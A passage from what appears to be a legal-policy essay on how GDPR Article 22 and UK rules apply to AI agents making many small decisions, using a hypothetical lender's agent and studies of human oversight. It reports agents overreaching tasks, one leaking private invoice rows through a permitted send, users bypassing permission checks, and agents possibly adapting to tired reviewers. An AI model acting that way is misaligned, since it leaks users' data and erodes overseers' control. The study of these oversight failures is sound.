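Mike also draws a distinction that may be more useful to courts than the general argument. When an app offers a ride to somebody else, a driver misses an opportunity, but his position on the platform stays the same and the app keeps no record that affects later offers. Mike calls this "transactional non-selection". When software flags a driver, penalises him or moves him down a ranking, it assesses him in a way that changes his standing and affects what he can get from then on. Mike calls this "positional assessment". In his view, it meets the threshold if the person can't easily reverse it and it determines access to something substantial, such as income or credit.

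In the lender example, the note "unreliable payer" changes the customer's standing. She doesn't know the note exists, and she can't reverse the change by paying on time if the agent never reconsiders the note. A refusal to waive one £12 fee is a missed opportunity for her, unless the agent refused because of the note.

However, the distinction makes the cumulative reading less necessary. Once a court finds that the note changed the customer's standing, it has one decision with lasting effects and doesn't need to add decisions together. Someone who holds the single-decision reading could accept Mike's test without changing their position.

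The distinction between a change of standing and a missed opportunity also gives odd results in some cases. Mike counts Ola's fines as a change of standing because they altered contractual rights, although a €10 fine need not affect any later offer. The Amsterdam appeal court counted the assignment of rides as an automated decision, although an unassigned ride is Mike's standard example of a missed opportunity. A driver who misses enough rides also loses a lot of income, whether or not any software has assessed him.

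The choice between the two readings matters most when an agent records no judgment. If the lender's agent keeps no notes and judges the customer afresh before each refusal, a court looking for a score, rank or label to treat as the decision would find only six separate refusals to waive £12. Unless the customer had a right to the waivers, the refusals could fall under Article 22 only on the cumulative reading.

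### What would link the steps

A court that wanted to add steps together could use several links, and each would group the lender's actions differently.

| Link | What it joins in the lender example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | All 60 actions | It also joins the acts of companies that have nothing to do with one another |
| Same controller | All 60 actions | A bank's mortgage and insurance departments may act for unrelated reasons |
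| Same purpose | All 60, if the purpose is to reduce missed payments | The controller writes the purpose |
| Reliance on the same memory or evaluation | Every action that used the note or led to it | Only the lender can easily check what the agent used |
| Time window | All 60, if the window is 90 days | Any length is arbitrary, and a cut on day 91 falls outside |

A sensible minimum requirement for adding decisions together is that they affect the same person and that the same controller is responsible for them. A court needs one person whose losses it can add up and one controller who is answerable for the total.

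Decisions could also be linked by their purpose, which the GDPR already requires controllers to specify, but the lender could avoid this link by defining its purposes narrowly. The ICO warns in its January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations may define purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks. Here a broad purpose would count against the lender, because "reduce missed payments" would link everything the agent did. The lender could instead list "message timing", "fee management" and "limit management" as separate purposes without changing what the agent does.

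Sharing an agent is not a good reason to link decisions either. The AEPD notes in its guidance on agents that one agent can work on several kinds of processing, and that one kind of processing can combine agents with other systems and human staff. If the lender divided the work among four agents that read each other's notes, the customer's position would be the same.

Reliance is the most convincing link because it is closest to the CJEU's reasoning about scores that a bank draws strongly on. Suppose the agent wrote the note on day 20, after one cut and one refused waiver. Those two actions did not rely on the note, but if the agent based the note on them, they belong to the same chain. If the agent timed the 40 messages only by when the customer usually reads her email, they are not part of the chain. That would leave 20 linked actions: the note, five cuts, six refusals and eight routings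 to the slower queue.

The lender could test whether the agent relied on the note by rerunning it without the note. One rerun would prove little, because an agent may not behave the same way each time, a vulnerability the AEPD lists, so the lender would have to run each version many times. If the agent refused a waiver in 90 of 100 runs with the note and in 30 of 100 without it, the note clearly affected the result but did not determine it.

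Even with a good link between the steps, a court would have to decide what follows if a human took part in one of them. If the court treats the 20 actions and the account closure as one decision, and an employee carefully reviewed the closure, the lender could argue that the whole decision had meaningful human involvement. The customer would then be worse off than if the court had assessed the cuts separately. To prevent this, a court should add up only the steps in which no human took a meaningful part. SCHUFA supports that rule, because the CJEU assessed the score separately from the bank's refusal.

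Decisions in the customer's favour also make adding harder. If the agent had raised her credit limit by £300 before cutting it by £500, the lender would say that she lost only £200. Subtracting gains from losses makes sense for a credit limit, which is a single figure, but it makes less sense across different kinds of effect, because a higher limit does not give her back the time she spent waiting for help.

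### Several companies' agents and one person

The cumulative reading is hardest to apply when different companies make the decisions. Suppose that in one month a customer's lender cuts her credit limit by £100, her phone company demands a £50 deposit, her insurer stops letting her pay her £240 premium monthly, and a furniture shop refuses to let her pay in instalments. An AI agent makes each decision. Each may be minor on its own, but together they could leave her unable to pay her rent.

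If the four agents acted independently, nobody can fairly be held responsible for their combined effect. No company knew what the others were doing, and finding out would have required sharing more data about her, which would intrude on her privacy. Her loss is as real as if one company had caused all of it, so harm alone can't justify adding decisions together.

The position changes if all four agents relied heavily on one credit agency's score. The agency would then have made one judgment about her and sold it four times, and it could foresee that many companies would use it. On the single-decision reading, the score matters if it leads to at least one serious outcome. On the cumulative reading, a court could also consider the score's combined effect across all four companies. SCHUFA does not settle whether a court can do this, because OQ's case concerned one bank, but allowing it would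 extend the ruling only slightly.

Agents may also react to one another. If the customer owes £900, the cuts to her limit from £2,000 to £1,500 raise the share of her credit she is using from 45% to 60%, even though she hasn't borrowed any more. If that percentage appears in her credit file, the phone company's agent may treat it as a sign of money trouble, and the lender's agent may later treat the phone company's demand for a deposit the same way. The GDPR makes organisations jointly responsible if they decide together why and how to process data, but these companies made no joint decision.

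A shared supplier makes responsibility harder to trace. The ICO's report on agentic AI lists the division of responsibilities along the supply chain as a new risk. If the four companies rent their agents from one supplier that only follows each company's instructions, the companies remain separate controllers. If the supplier pools the data its agents store about the customer and uses it for its own purposes, it begins to resemble a credit agency. A court would then have one controller and one set of evaluations to assess.

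### What regulators have said about agents

The AEPD's February 2026 guidance on agents covers Article 22 and "other automated actions" under separate headings, then covers risk management, including the side effects of processing. Among other measures, the AEPD recommends making agents' actions reversible and requiring human supervision of tools that could have a greater impact. A lender that followed this division would probably classify most of its agent's 60 actions as "other" and manage them as risks. In practice, that is close to the single-decision reading, though the AEPD says it is not analysing whether any specific use of agents complies with the law.

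Reversibility would help the customer only if an employee looked at her account and noticed the problem. The lender could then restore her £2,000 limit in a moment. But if supervision is assigned according to the tool the agent uses, an employee may never look. A tool that closes accounts would need a supervisor, while one that sorts support requests might not, even if the agent used it against the same customer eight times.

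One of the AEPD's privacy measures could make the customer's position worse. The AEPD suggests strict retention periods for what agents remember about people and, in some cases, no stored memory at all. This limits how long a label like "unreliable payer" can affect someone. But an agent that stores nothing leaves no note that the customer could challenge as a decision under SCHUFA, even if it reaches the same conclusion every time. As more companies adopt such measures, the customer's rights will depend more on the cumulative reading.

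In its January report, the ICO expects agents to result in "a larger amount of automated decision-making" and stresses that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use. But making more decisions is different from making a larger one, and the report's summary does not discuss combined effects. The ICO also finds that an agent's design, including which data and tools the agent can reach, affects how data protection law applies. This is consistent with linking decisions when one relies on another, because the design determines which steps can depend on earlier ones.

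The draft guidance on automated decisions promised in the report came out on 31 March. Its section on when the UK rules apply has no example involving an agent, so the example of the factory worker's pay remains the closest guide. If the ICO added a sentence saying whether that example concerns a single shift or a whole year, UK lenders would have a much clearer idea of whether the rules apply to them.

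### The lender's customer under both readings

The table compares the two readings of the 20 actions linked by reliance under three endings: the account stays open, an employee closes it after six seconds, or an employee closes it after a proper review. The answers are inferences.

| Ending | Single-decision reading | Cumulative reading |
|---|---|---|
| Account stays open | Article 22 may cover each cut, and the note if a serious step relied on it heavily. The refusals and routings fall outside | Article 22 probably covers the 20 actions together |
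| Closure after six seconds | It covers the closure. The earlier actions stand as above | It covers the closure and the 20 actions together |
| Closure after a proper review | The closure falls outside, unless it depended heavily on the note. The earlier actions stand as above | It probably still covers the 20 actions, but not the closure, with the same exception |

If the account stays open, the cumulative reading still requires a judgment about the total effect. The customer would rely on WP251's example of a lower credit card limit, while the lender would point out that she still has a £1,500 limit and that the £72 in fees comes to 80p a day. The answer could depend on her balance. If she owes £1,450, the cuts have reduced what she can still spend from £550 to £50.

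How much she needs the cumulative reading depends on her contract. If the court finds that each cut has a legal effect, Article 22 can apply to each cut on its own. If it doesn't, the note may be the only single decision serious enough for her to rely on, and she could have no protection under Article 22 unless the steps are added together.

Treating the linked actions as one decision would cause the lender more legal difficulty in the EU than in the UK, because an EU lender would need an exception for them and would have trouble showing that a slower support queue was necessary for a credit contract.

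A closure approved in six seconds is serious and almost certainly solely automated, so Article 22 applies on either reading. The readings differ on how many of the other decisions made during the 90 days it also covers. An employee who reconsidered only the closure might reopen the account but leave the £1,500 limit and the note in place, and on day 91 the agent would go back to treating the customer as an unreliable payer.

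## Whether a person can review a stream of agent actions

The lender could avoid the dispute over adding small decisions together if an employee were meaningfully involved in each one before it took effect. Whether that is realistic depends on how many actions the agent takes and how long a person can pay attention to them.

Suppose the lender has 15,000 customers, and the agent takes 60 actions on each of them every 90 days, as it did with the customer in the example. That is 10,000 actions a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 333 hours, so the lender would need 48 people reviewing for seven hours a day. If the reviewers earn £20 an hour, each review costs 67p. That is a reasonable price for reviewing a £100 credit cut, but few lenders would pay it to check whether a message should go out at eight or nine.

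Two-thirds of the actions are messages, which Article 22 probably doesn't cover. Reviewing only the credit cuts and the notes on file would mean 1,000 actions a day, or about 33 hours of work split among five people. The refused waivers and slower queues may also count on the cumulative reading, which would bring the total to about 111 hours.

The table compares six ways of organising the work for all 10,000 actions. The loads are invented, and the last column is an inference from the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful human involvement.

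| Arrangement | Assumed daily load | Hours a day | Meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 10,000 actions at 2 minutes | 333 | Yes, if the reviewer really considers each one |
| Approval in batches | 10,000 summaries at 6 seconds | 17 | No |
| Approval of a plan in advance | 167 customer plans at 10 minutes | 28 | At most for actions that the plan fixes |
| Escalation of exceptions | 500 actions at 2 minutes | 17 | Only for the escalated actions |
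| Sampling | 500 actions at 2 minutes | 17 | Only for the sampled actions, if the check comes first |
| Review afterwards | 50 complaints at 30 minutes | 25 | No, because it comes too late |

### Approving every action

Under this arrangement, the agent shows a person each action before taking it and waits for an answer. A reviewer with the customer's records, enough training and the power to refuse could meet the ICO's criteria every time, but people quickly get worse at this work.

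Most of the data come from coding agents, which ask users for permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The lender's reviewers would reach their fiftieth request after an hour and 40 minutes if they spent two minutes on each action, or after five minutes if they spent six seconds.

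Anthropic published these results to promote the automated check, which it was about to make the default setting. The testers were also working in a test environment on a project that wasn't theirs, so they lost nothing by approving a bad command. Developers might take more care with their own files. But the lender's employee is in a similar position to the testers, because the harm from a bad approval falls on somebody else.

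Some of these failures may come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may also reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver. A lender therefore shouldn't take a long record of approvals as evidence that its staff agree with the agent, or as a reason to give the agent more freedom.

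Reviewers also need to know what the agent did earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests that look harmless unless they are connected with earlier steps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send report.csv to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, but it has filled the file with the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep private. The lender's reviewer has a similar problem, because a request to cut a limit by £100 doesn't show the four earlier cuts.

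The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers in four groups, who made 960 decisions between them. Half of the requests were unsafe. Three of the groups saw the following:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
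| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from spelling out the consequence could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the consequence statement. This matters for the lender because a note that leads to a refusal, a slower queue and then a closure is such a chain.

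At 33 seconds each, 10,000 reviews would take 92 hours instead of 333. But at that speed the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and each made only 12 decisions. They also had more reason to stay alert than a real reviewer, who may see one bad action in a hundred rather than one in two.

Many users respond to constant approval requests by switching them off. Anthropic found that 62% of its coding agent's users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of sessions in which users let the agent approve everything itself rose with experience, from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions.

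Switching off approval requests is risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. A lender could stop its employees from switching off the requests, but it would be harder to stop them from clicking "approve" without reading.

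### Approving actions in batches

The employee in the lender example approved 200 summaries in 20 minutes. At that pace, approving the 10,000 daily actions would take about 17 hours, a twentieth of the time needed for two-minute reviews. The employee was that fast because they didn't open the files, which is also why the approvals fail the ICO's criteria.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind work that anticipates attackers using harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias.

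The best evidence on how batch review works in practice comes from *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's report on hiring at more than 30 employers. The employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO did not audit them or examine what happened to candidates, so its findings can't show how common poor review is across the economy or how many people lost a job because of it.

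A typical hiring tool scored candidates on their written applications, tests or interview answers, and a hiring manager then used a dashboard to choose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers. The same process could therefore give real human consideration to successful candidates but not to unsuccessful ones.

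In the ICO's case study, the software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button for each one.

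The manager's behaviour makes sense for the employer. ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reviewing each application for two minutes would again take 333 hours. If managers instead spend ten minutes on each of the 300 highest scorers, they need only 50 hours and will probably find 100 good recruits. No person considers the other 9,700 applicants, and the company has little reason to notice if some of them deserved consideration.

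Most employers thought their software only supported human decisions, so they had not put the required safeguards in place, although many had ordinary procedures for challenging a hiring decision. Their mistake also casts doubt on surveys that ask organisations about oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of AI adopters in which 84% said they checked the outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight, but a manager who glances at a dashboard could honestly report checking outputs.

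Batch approval is easier to defend when the same fact decides every case. If a lender's payment system fails and 200 customers appear to miss a payment, an employee can investigate the failure once and cancel all 200 penalties, having considered the fact that matters to each customer. Closing 200 accounts for different reasons is harder to defend as a batch, because no single fact justifies all the closures.

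### Approving a plan in advance

An agent can also propose a plan for a person to approve or change before the agent acts. If the lender's agent proposed one 90-day plan per customer, employees would have to read about 167 plans a day. At ten minutes each, that would take 28 hours.

People seem to review plans more carefully than single requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of that difference may arise because developers often change their minds about how to build something, rather than because they catch errors. But a plan shows how the steps fit together, unlike a request for one step.

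Rules that people write in advance have done less well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people could stop an agent from doing more than its task required. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their main analysis beforehand. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than those who approved actions as they came up. Only 16 of them wrote rules, but the researchers later added more and found a similar result.

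Approval at each step was also unreliable. Participants who reviewed each step approved 40% of the requests they saw that went beyond the task, compared with 67% for participants who had written rules. Those rules had already filtered which requests reached the second group, so the higher rate doesn't prove that writing rules made them careless.

Whether approving a plan counts as meaningful involvement should depend on what the plan leaves the agent to decide. Suppose an employee reads a customer's payment history and approves a £100 cut to her limit if she misses her July payment. The employee has considered her case and settled the outcome before it takes effect. If the plan instead lets the agent "adjust the limit as needed", the agent still makes the decision. Even a precise plan can go out of date. If she misses the July payment because she is in hospital, an employee who approved the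 plan in May has not considered that.

Some software lets a reviewer do more than accept or reject an action. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control to a person, who can change the action's details or add context before it goes ahead. An employee who changed a proposed £100 cut to £50 would leave much better evidence of having thought about the customer than one who clicked "approve".

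### Escalating exceptions

With escalation, software handles routine actions and passes doubtful or serious ones to a person. This requires far fewer reviewers, and supporters argue that it is also safer.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems, one that sends a human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The second has more human oversight but a worse outcome, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes a careless approval more likely. This result comes from a model rather than observations of real reviewers, but it is consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured among its testers.

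A rough calculation shows how much escalation could help the lender. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily actions are serious mistakes, and employees have 17 hours to find them:

- If they spend six seconds on every action and catch 5% of the mistakes, they stop 5.
- If they spend two minutes on each of 500 random actions, they see about 5 mistakes. If they catch four-fifths of those, they stop 4.
- If software picks 500 suspicious actions that include 60 of the mistakes, and they catch four-fifths of those, they stop 48.

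The catch rates are assumptions, although 5% is roughly the rate Anthropic's testers achieved after 50 requests. The gain comes entirely from the software's choice of cases, because spending longer on a random selection stops no more mistakes than rushing through everything.

Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. A language model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap.

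Anthropic also argues that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters, not approving every action. Its experienced users approve less but interrupt more, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. The company takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but an agent working without approvals may also go wrong more often and need more correction. Either way, a developer who interrupts is watching one agent do one job, while nobody at the lender is watching 15,000 accounts.

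On Anthropic's wider service for businesses and developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic opposes rules requiring manual approval of every action, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if lawmakers agreed, but the experiments support its argument.

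Human review can also make outcomes worse. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) accepts that automation can produce quicker and more consistent decisions than people do. One of the lender's reviewers might excuse a missed payment that another punishes, or might be harder on customers with foreign names. If the software had treated those customers fairly, the reviewer would be adding discrimination. Review also causes delay. If 1,200 cases arrive each day and staff can handle 1,000, after ten working days a new case waits two days before anyone opens it.

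People whose cases the software doesn't escalate still get no human review. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a hiring tool that automatically rejects everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview the highest scorers and reject the others without considering every application. The ICO regards both groups of rejections as solely automated. Only candidates whom a manager appoints or rejects on the basis of an interview receive a decision with human involvement.

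By the same reasoning, the 9,500 actions that the lender's software doesn't escalate remain solely automated, however well employees handle the other 500. The software also determines which customers get human review, which is a particular problem when it makes an error with high confidence. For example, if it mistakenly assigns a high probability to a customer being an unreliable payer, it treats her case as routine rather than escalating it.

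A series of small cuts can also avoid review. If the lender escalates only credit cuts above £200, five cuts of £100 never reach an employee. The lender could escalate on the running total instead. With a limit of £300 in cuts over 90 days, the agent would have to stop before the fourth cut and show an employee all four together. The employee could refuse the fourth and reverse the first three, but nobody would have reviewed those three before they took effect.

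### Why checking a sample is not enough

The ICO objects to spot checks because they leave some people without any human involvement. Its objection concerns each person's legal position, not how many errors a company catches. If a company could count its checks of 500 other cases as human involvement in a customer's own case, it could choose a very small sample and remove everyone's protection.

In the hiring report, the ICO gives employers a choice between real human involvement for every candidate and solely automated decisions with the legal safeguards. A UK lender that believes it would catch more errors by reviewing only samples or escalated cases can therefore do so, as long as it gives the safeguards to customers affected by significant decisions that no one reviewed. In the EU, the lender would also need one of Article 22's exceptions.

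Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) noted that the guidance was still not final in August. The ICO must also produce a statutory code on AI, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases. In May, it announced that it would write guidance on agentic AI in 2026/27 (ICO, 2026). That guidance would be a natural place to explain how the "every decision" rule applies to an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

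Sampling can instead find faults that no single file reveals. If employees check 500 random actions a day for 20 days, they can estimate a 1% error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, provided they recognise errors when they see them. Comparing many files can also expose discrimination. Suppose the agent refuses to waive fees for 40% of the women who ask and 30% of the men who ask, although their payment records are similar. Each refusal may look sensible to the employee who reads it, because the difference appears only in the totals.

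Many of the employers in the ICO's study had not fully assessed whether their hiring outcomes were biased, though a few reviewed outcomes regularly. Without such a review, an employer can't tell whether its managers correct the software's bias, leave it unchanged or add their own. The ICO's study doesn't show this either, because it covered the employers' processes and not who got the jobs.

### Reviewing actions afterwards

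The cheapest arrangement for the lender may be to let the agent act and have employees review only the actions customers challenge. If customers challenged 50 of the 10,000 actions each day and each review took half an hour, employees would need 25 hours a day in total. They could study those cases properly, with the customer's own explanation to consider.

Such a review comes too late to count as meaningful involvement, and it depends on people knowing that something has happened to them. Few customers would complain about a slower support queue they had never heard of. When the Dutch regulator fined Uber, its deputy chair said the company had deactivated drivers without warning, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the earliest incidents happened eight years before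 the fine.

Later review works best for actions that the company can fully undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, but it used a language model to classify the actions and looked at each one separately. The lender's agent can reverse a credit cut in a second, so the cut would look harmless in such a count, even if a shop had declined the customer's card in the meantime and she had to leave her shopping behind.

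A short delay can let a person review a decision before it takes effect. If the lender announced each credit cut seven days in advance, an employee could consider the customer's objection while her limit was still £2,000. Cuts that customers didn't object to would still have no human involvement.

### Making careful review possible

Companies can give reviewers fewer decisions instead of asking them to work faster. Rather than make five separate cuts, the lender's agent could propose one new limit per customer every 90 days, along with the evidence for it, and leave the limit alone in between. Employees would then have 167 proposals a day, or 28 hours of work at ten minutes each. They would see a £500 reduction as a single change, and the customer would face one decision that she could understand and challenge. The lender would react more slowly, because a customer who got into trouble in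 the second week would keep her full limit until the next review.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) sets out further measures for keeping reviewers effective. Companies can move staff between tasks, or between work with and without AI, so that they don't spend whole days approving an agent's output. Reviewers should have the expertise to judge that output and shouldn't benefit from approving it. At the lender, that would rule out a reviewer whose bonus depends on closing risky accounts. Companies can also track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire, which could mean that the agent is adapting to weaker oversight.

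The same work also recommends testing reviewers with planted errors. Suppose the lender adds 20 false closure recommendations to a reviewer's files over a month, with a safeguard that stops them from closing real accounts. If the reviewer catches 18, the lender has good evidence that its reviews can change outcomes. If the reviewer catches three, the lender's process performs about as well as Anthropic's testers did, and the lender should stop describing closures made through that process as human decisions until it has fixed the problem.

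## What people can demand when no human decided

If no one meaningfully reviews an agent's actions, each action that counts as a decision and affects the customer seriously enough is solely automated. The customer can then ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a person review it. But the lender's customer first has to work out which of 60 actions to ask about.

### A ban in the EU, permission in the UK

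In the EU, the lender's agent may make a significant decision alone only if one of Article 22's three exceptions applies, and all three are hard to apply to agents. Explicit consent must be specific, and a customer can't specifically agree to steps the agent has yet to choose. The contract exception covers only steps that are necessary for the contract. A cut that keeps a customer's debt affordable may qualify, but a slower support queue hardly does. A statute can authorise automated decisions, but one about credit scoring may not cover how a lender treats existing customers.

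UK law generally allows software to make significant decisions alone, with two main limits under Article 22B. If the decision uses sensitive data, the controller needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. The controller also can't base any such decision on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime. A lender that stays within these limits still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, but it doesn't need a special exception for automation.

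| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22B to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Software may not make significant decisions alone | Software may make them |
| What the lender needs | Contract, statute or explicit consent | Safeguards, and stricter grounds for sensitive data |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give a view, a way to contest | The same three, plus information about the decisions |
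| Who can add safeguards | Lawmakers, by amending the GDPR or authorising decisions by statute | A minister, with Parliament's approval |

If no exception covers an EU lender's automated decision, the decision is unlawful even if it was fair. In the UK, the same decision is lawful as long as the lender offers the required safeguards, so nothing changes unless the customer objects.

People can claim compensation for an unlawful decision, and this remedy suits small decisions better than Article 22 does. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the CJEU held that people must prove actual damage, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. The customer could therefore claim for small losses if she proved an infringement. But she may be unable to prove one under Article 22, because the decisions may not meet its threshold.

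Human intervention on request is also slow compared with an agent. The GDPR generally gives a controller a month to respond, and in that time the lender's agent, at its usual rate, would take about 20 more actions on her account. Article 22 doesn't specify how much the reviewer must look at. An employee who examines only the fifth cut may see that her file describes her as an unreliable payer, find the cut reasonable, and never ask where the description came from.

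### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued on 19 November 2025, would change Article 22. It is the data part of the Digital Omnibus package, separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. Article 22 would change from a right not to face an automated decision to a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the existing three exceptions applied.

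That change matters less than it may seem, because the exceptions would stay the same and the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition. But a court might interpret the exceptions more narrowly as limits on a right than as conditions for a permission.

The more practical change concerned contracts. A customer can now argue that an automated decision wasn't necessary because an employee could have made it. The European Commission wanted the contract exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". It said this would increase legal certainty. If several automated methods worked equally well, the controller would have to use the least intrusive one.

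The digital rights network EDRi saw this as weakening one of the GDPR's key safeguards. In *The Digital Omnibus* (March 2026), it welcomed the first draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, because the draft dropped the change to Article 22. EDRi still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package.

The relief was partly premature. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, explains that several governments had asked to keep the prohibition with limited exemptions, and the new draft did so. But the draft's preamble restored the point about contracts, so a lender would not have to show that only software could make the decision. The Council presidency, the government chairing the talks, said this would make the article easier to apply to contracts. The Council had rejected the new structure, but because courts use a preamble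 to interpret a law, the draft kept much of the practical benefit for companies.

The preamble to the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), makes the same point. The draft also applies the exceptions to "such processing", whereas the current law applies them to the decision. The GDPR defines processing as an operation "or set of operations", so a lender could argue that one exception covers a whole series of steps. The customer could reply that if one exception covers all the steps, their effects should be assessed together too. The Council's explanation does not suggest that it intended either result.

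Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, thinks the governments have given up too much. It complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus package has moved in entirely the wrong direction, though the complaint is about the package in general and not Article 22.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that governments had agreed on a negotiating position. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, lists changes on AI training and sensitive data but does not mention Article 22, so the May draft is still better evidence of what governments want on that article.

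Parliament has not adopted a position. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees, published in June, largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, which the privacy organisation noyb analysed in its *Ranking*. Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February, after which the two institutions can negotiate. Article 22 stays as it is until they agree and the new law applies.

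The easier contract test would help the lender with the credit cuts, because the lender would no longer have to explain why an employee couldn't have made five decisions in 90 days. The test would help much less with the slower queue. Neither the European Commission's wording nor the Council's May draft contains a rule on adding small decisions together.

### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU decided Dun & Bradstreet in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. The agency resisted, partly on grounds of trade secrecy, and a court in Vienna eventually referred the dispute to the CJEU.

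The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one.

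The Court held that a controller who thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the controller's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. National law may not impose a blanket rule denying access to trade secrets.

This procedure assumes that the controller has the secret. A lender that rents its agent may not know how the supplier's language model works, so it has little to hand over. But the kind of explanation the Court suggested doesn't require that knowledge. The lender can rerun the agent with changes to the customer's data to see whether the decision changes, if it has kept her records and the supplier still offers the same version of the model.

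### Explaining 60 actions

The lender could send the customer a log of all 60 actions. It would be complete, but two-thirds of it would be about messages, and it wouldn't show that the note on day 20 influenced what came later. The CJEU's objection to describing every step applies to this log. A log is more useful to a regulator or an expert working for the customer, who can check the lender's explanation against it.

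A summary is easier to read, but if the agent writes it, it may be no more reliable than the one the employee approved in six seconds. The agent's stated reason for refusing a waiver may not be what caused the refusal, so the lender would have to test that reason before sending it.

The most useful explanation would cover the few steps that changed the result. Suppose the agent wrote the note because the customer missed two payments, and she then asked for five more waivers. At the refusal rates in the earlier rerun example (90% with the note, 30% without), the note raised the expected number of refusals from 1.5 to 4.5. The lender could tell her that it labeled her an unreliable payer because of the two missed payments, that the label probably accounts for about three of the five later refusals, and that one payment on time would have prevented the label.

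That explanation takes three lines and gives her something to dispute. It isn't certain, because nobody can know which three refusals the note caused. The lender might therefore prefer to leave out the percentages, but a customer deciding whether to complain would want to know that the label tripled her chance of a refusal.

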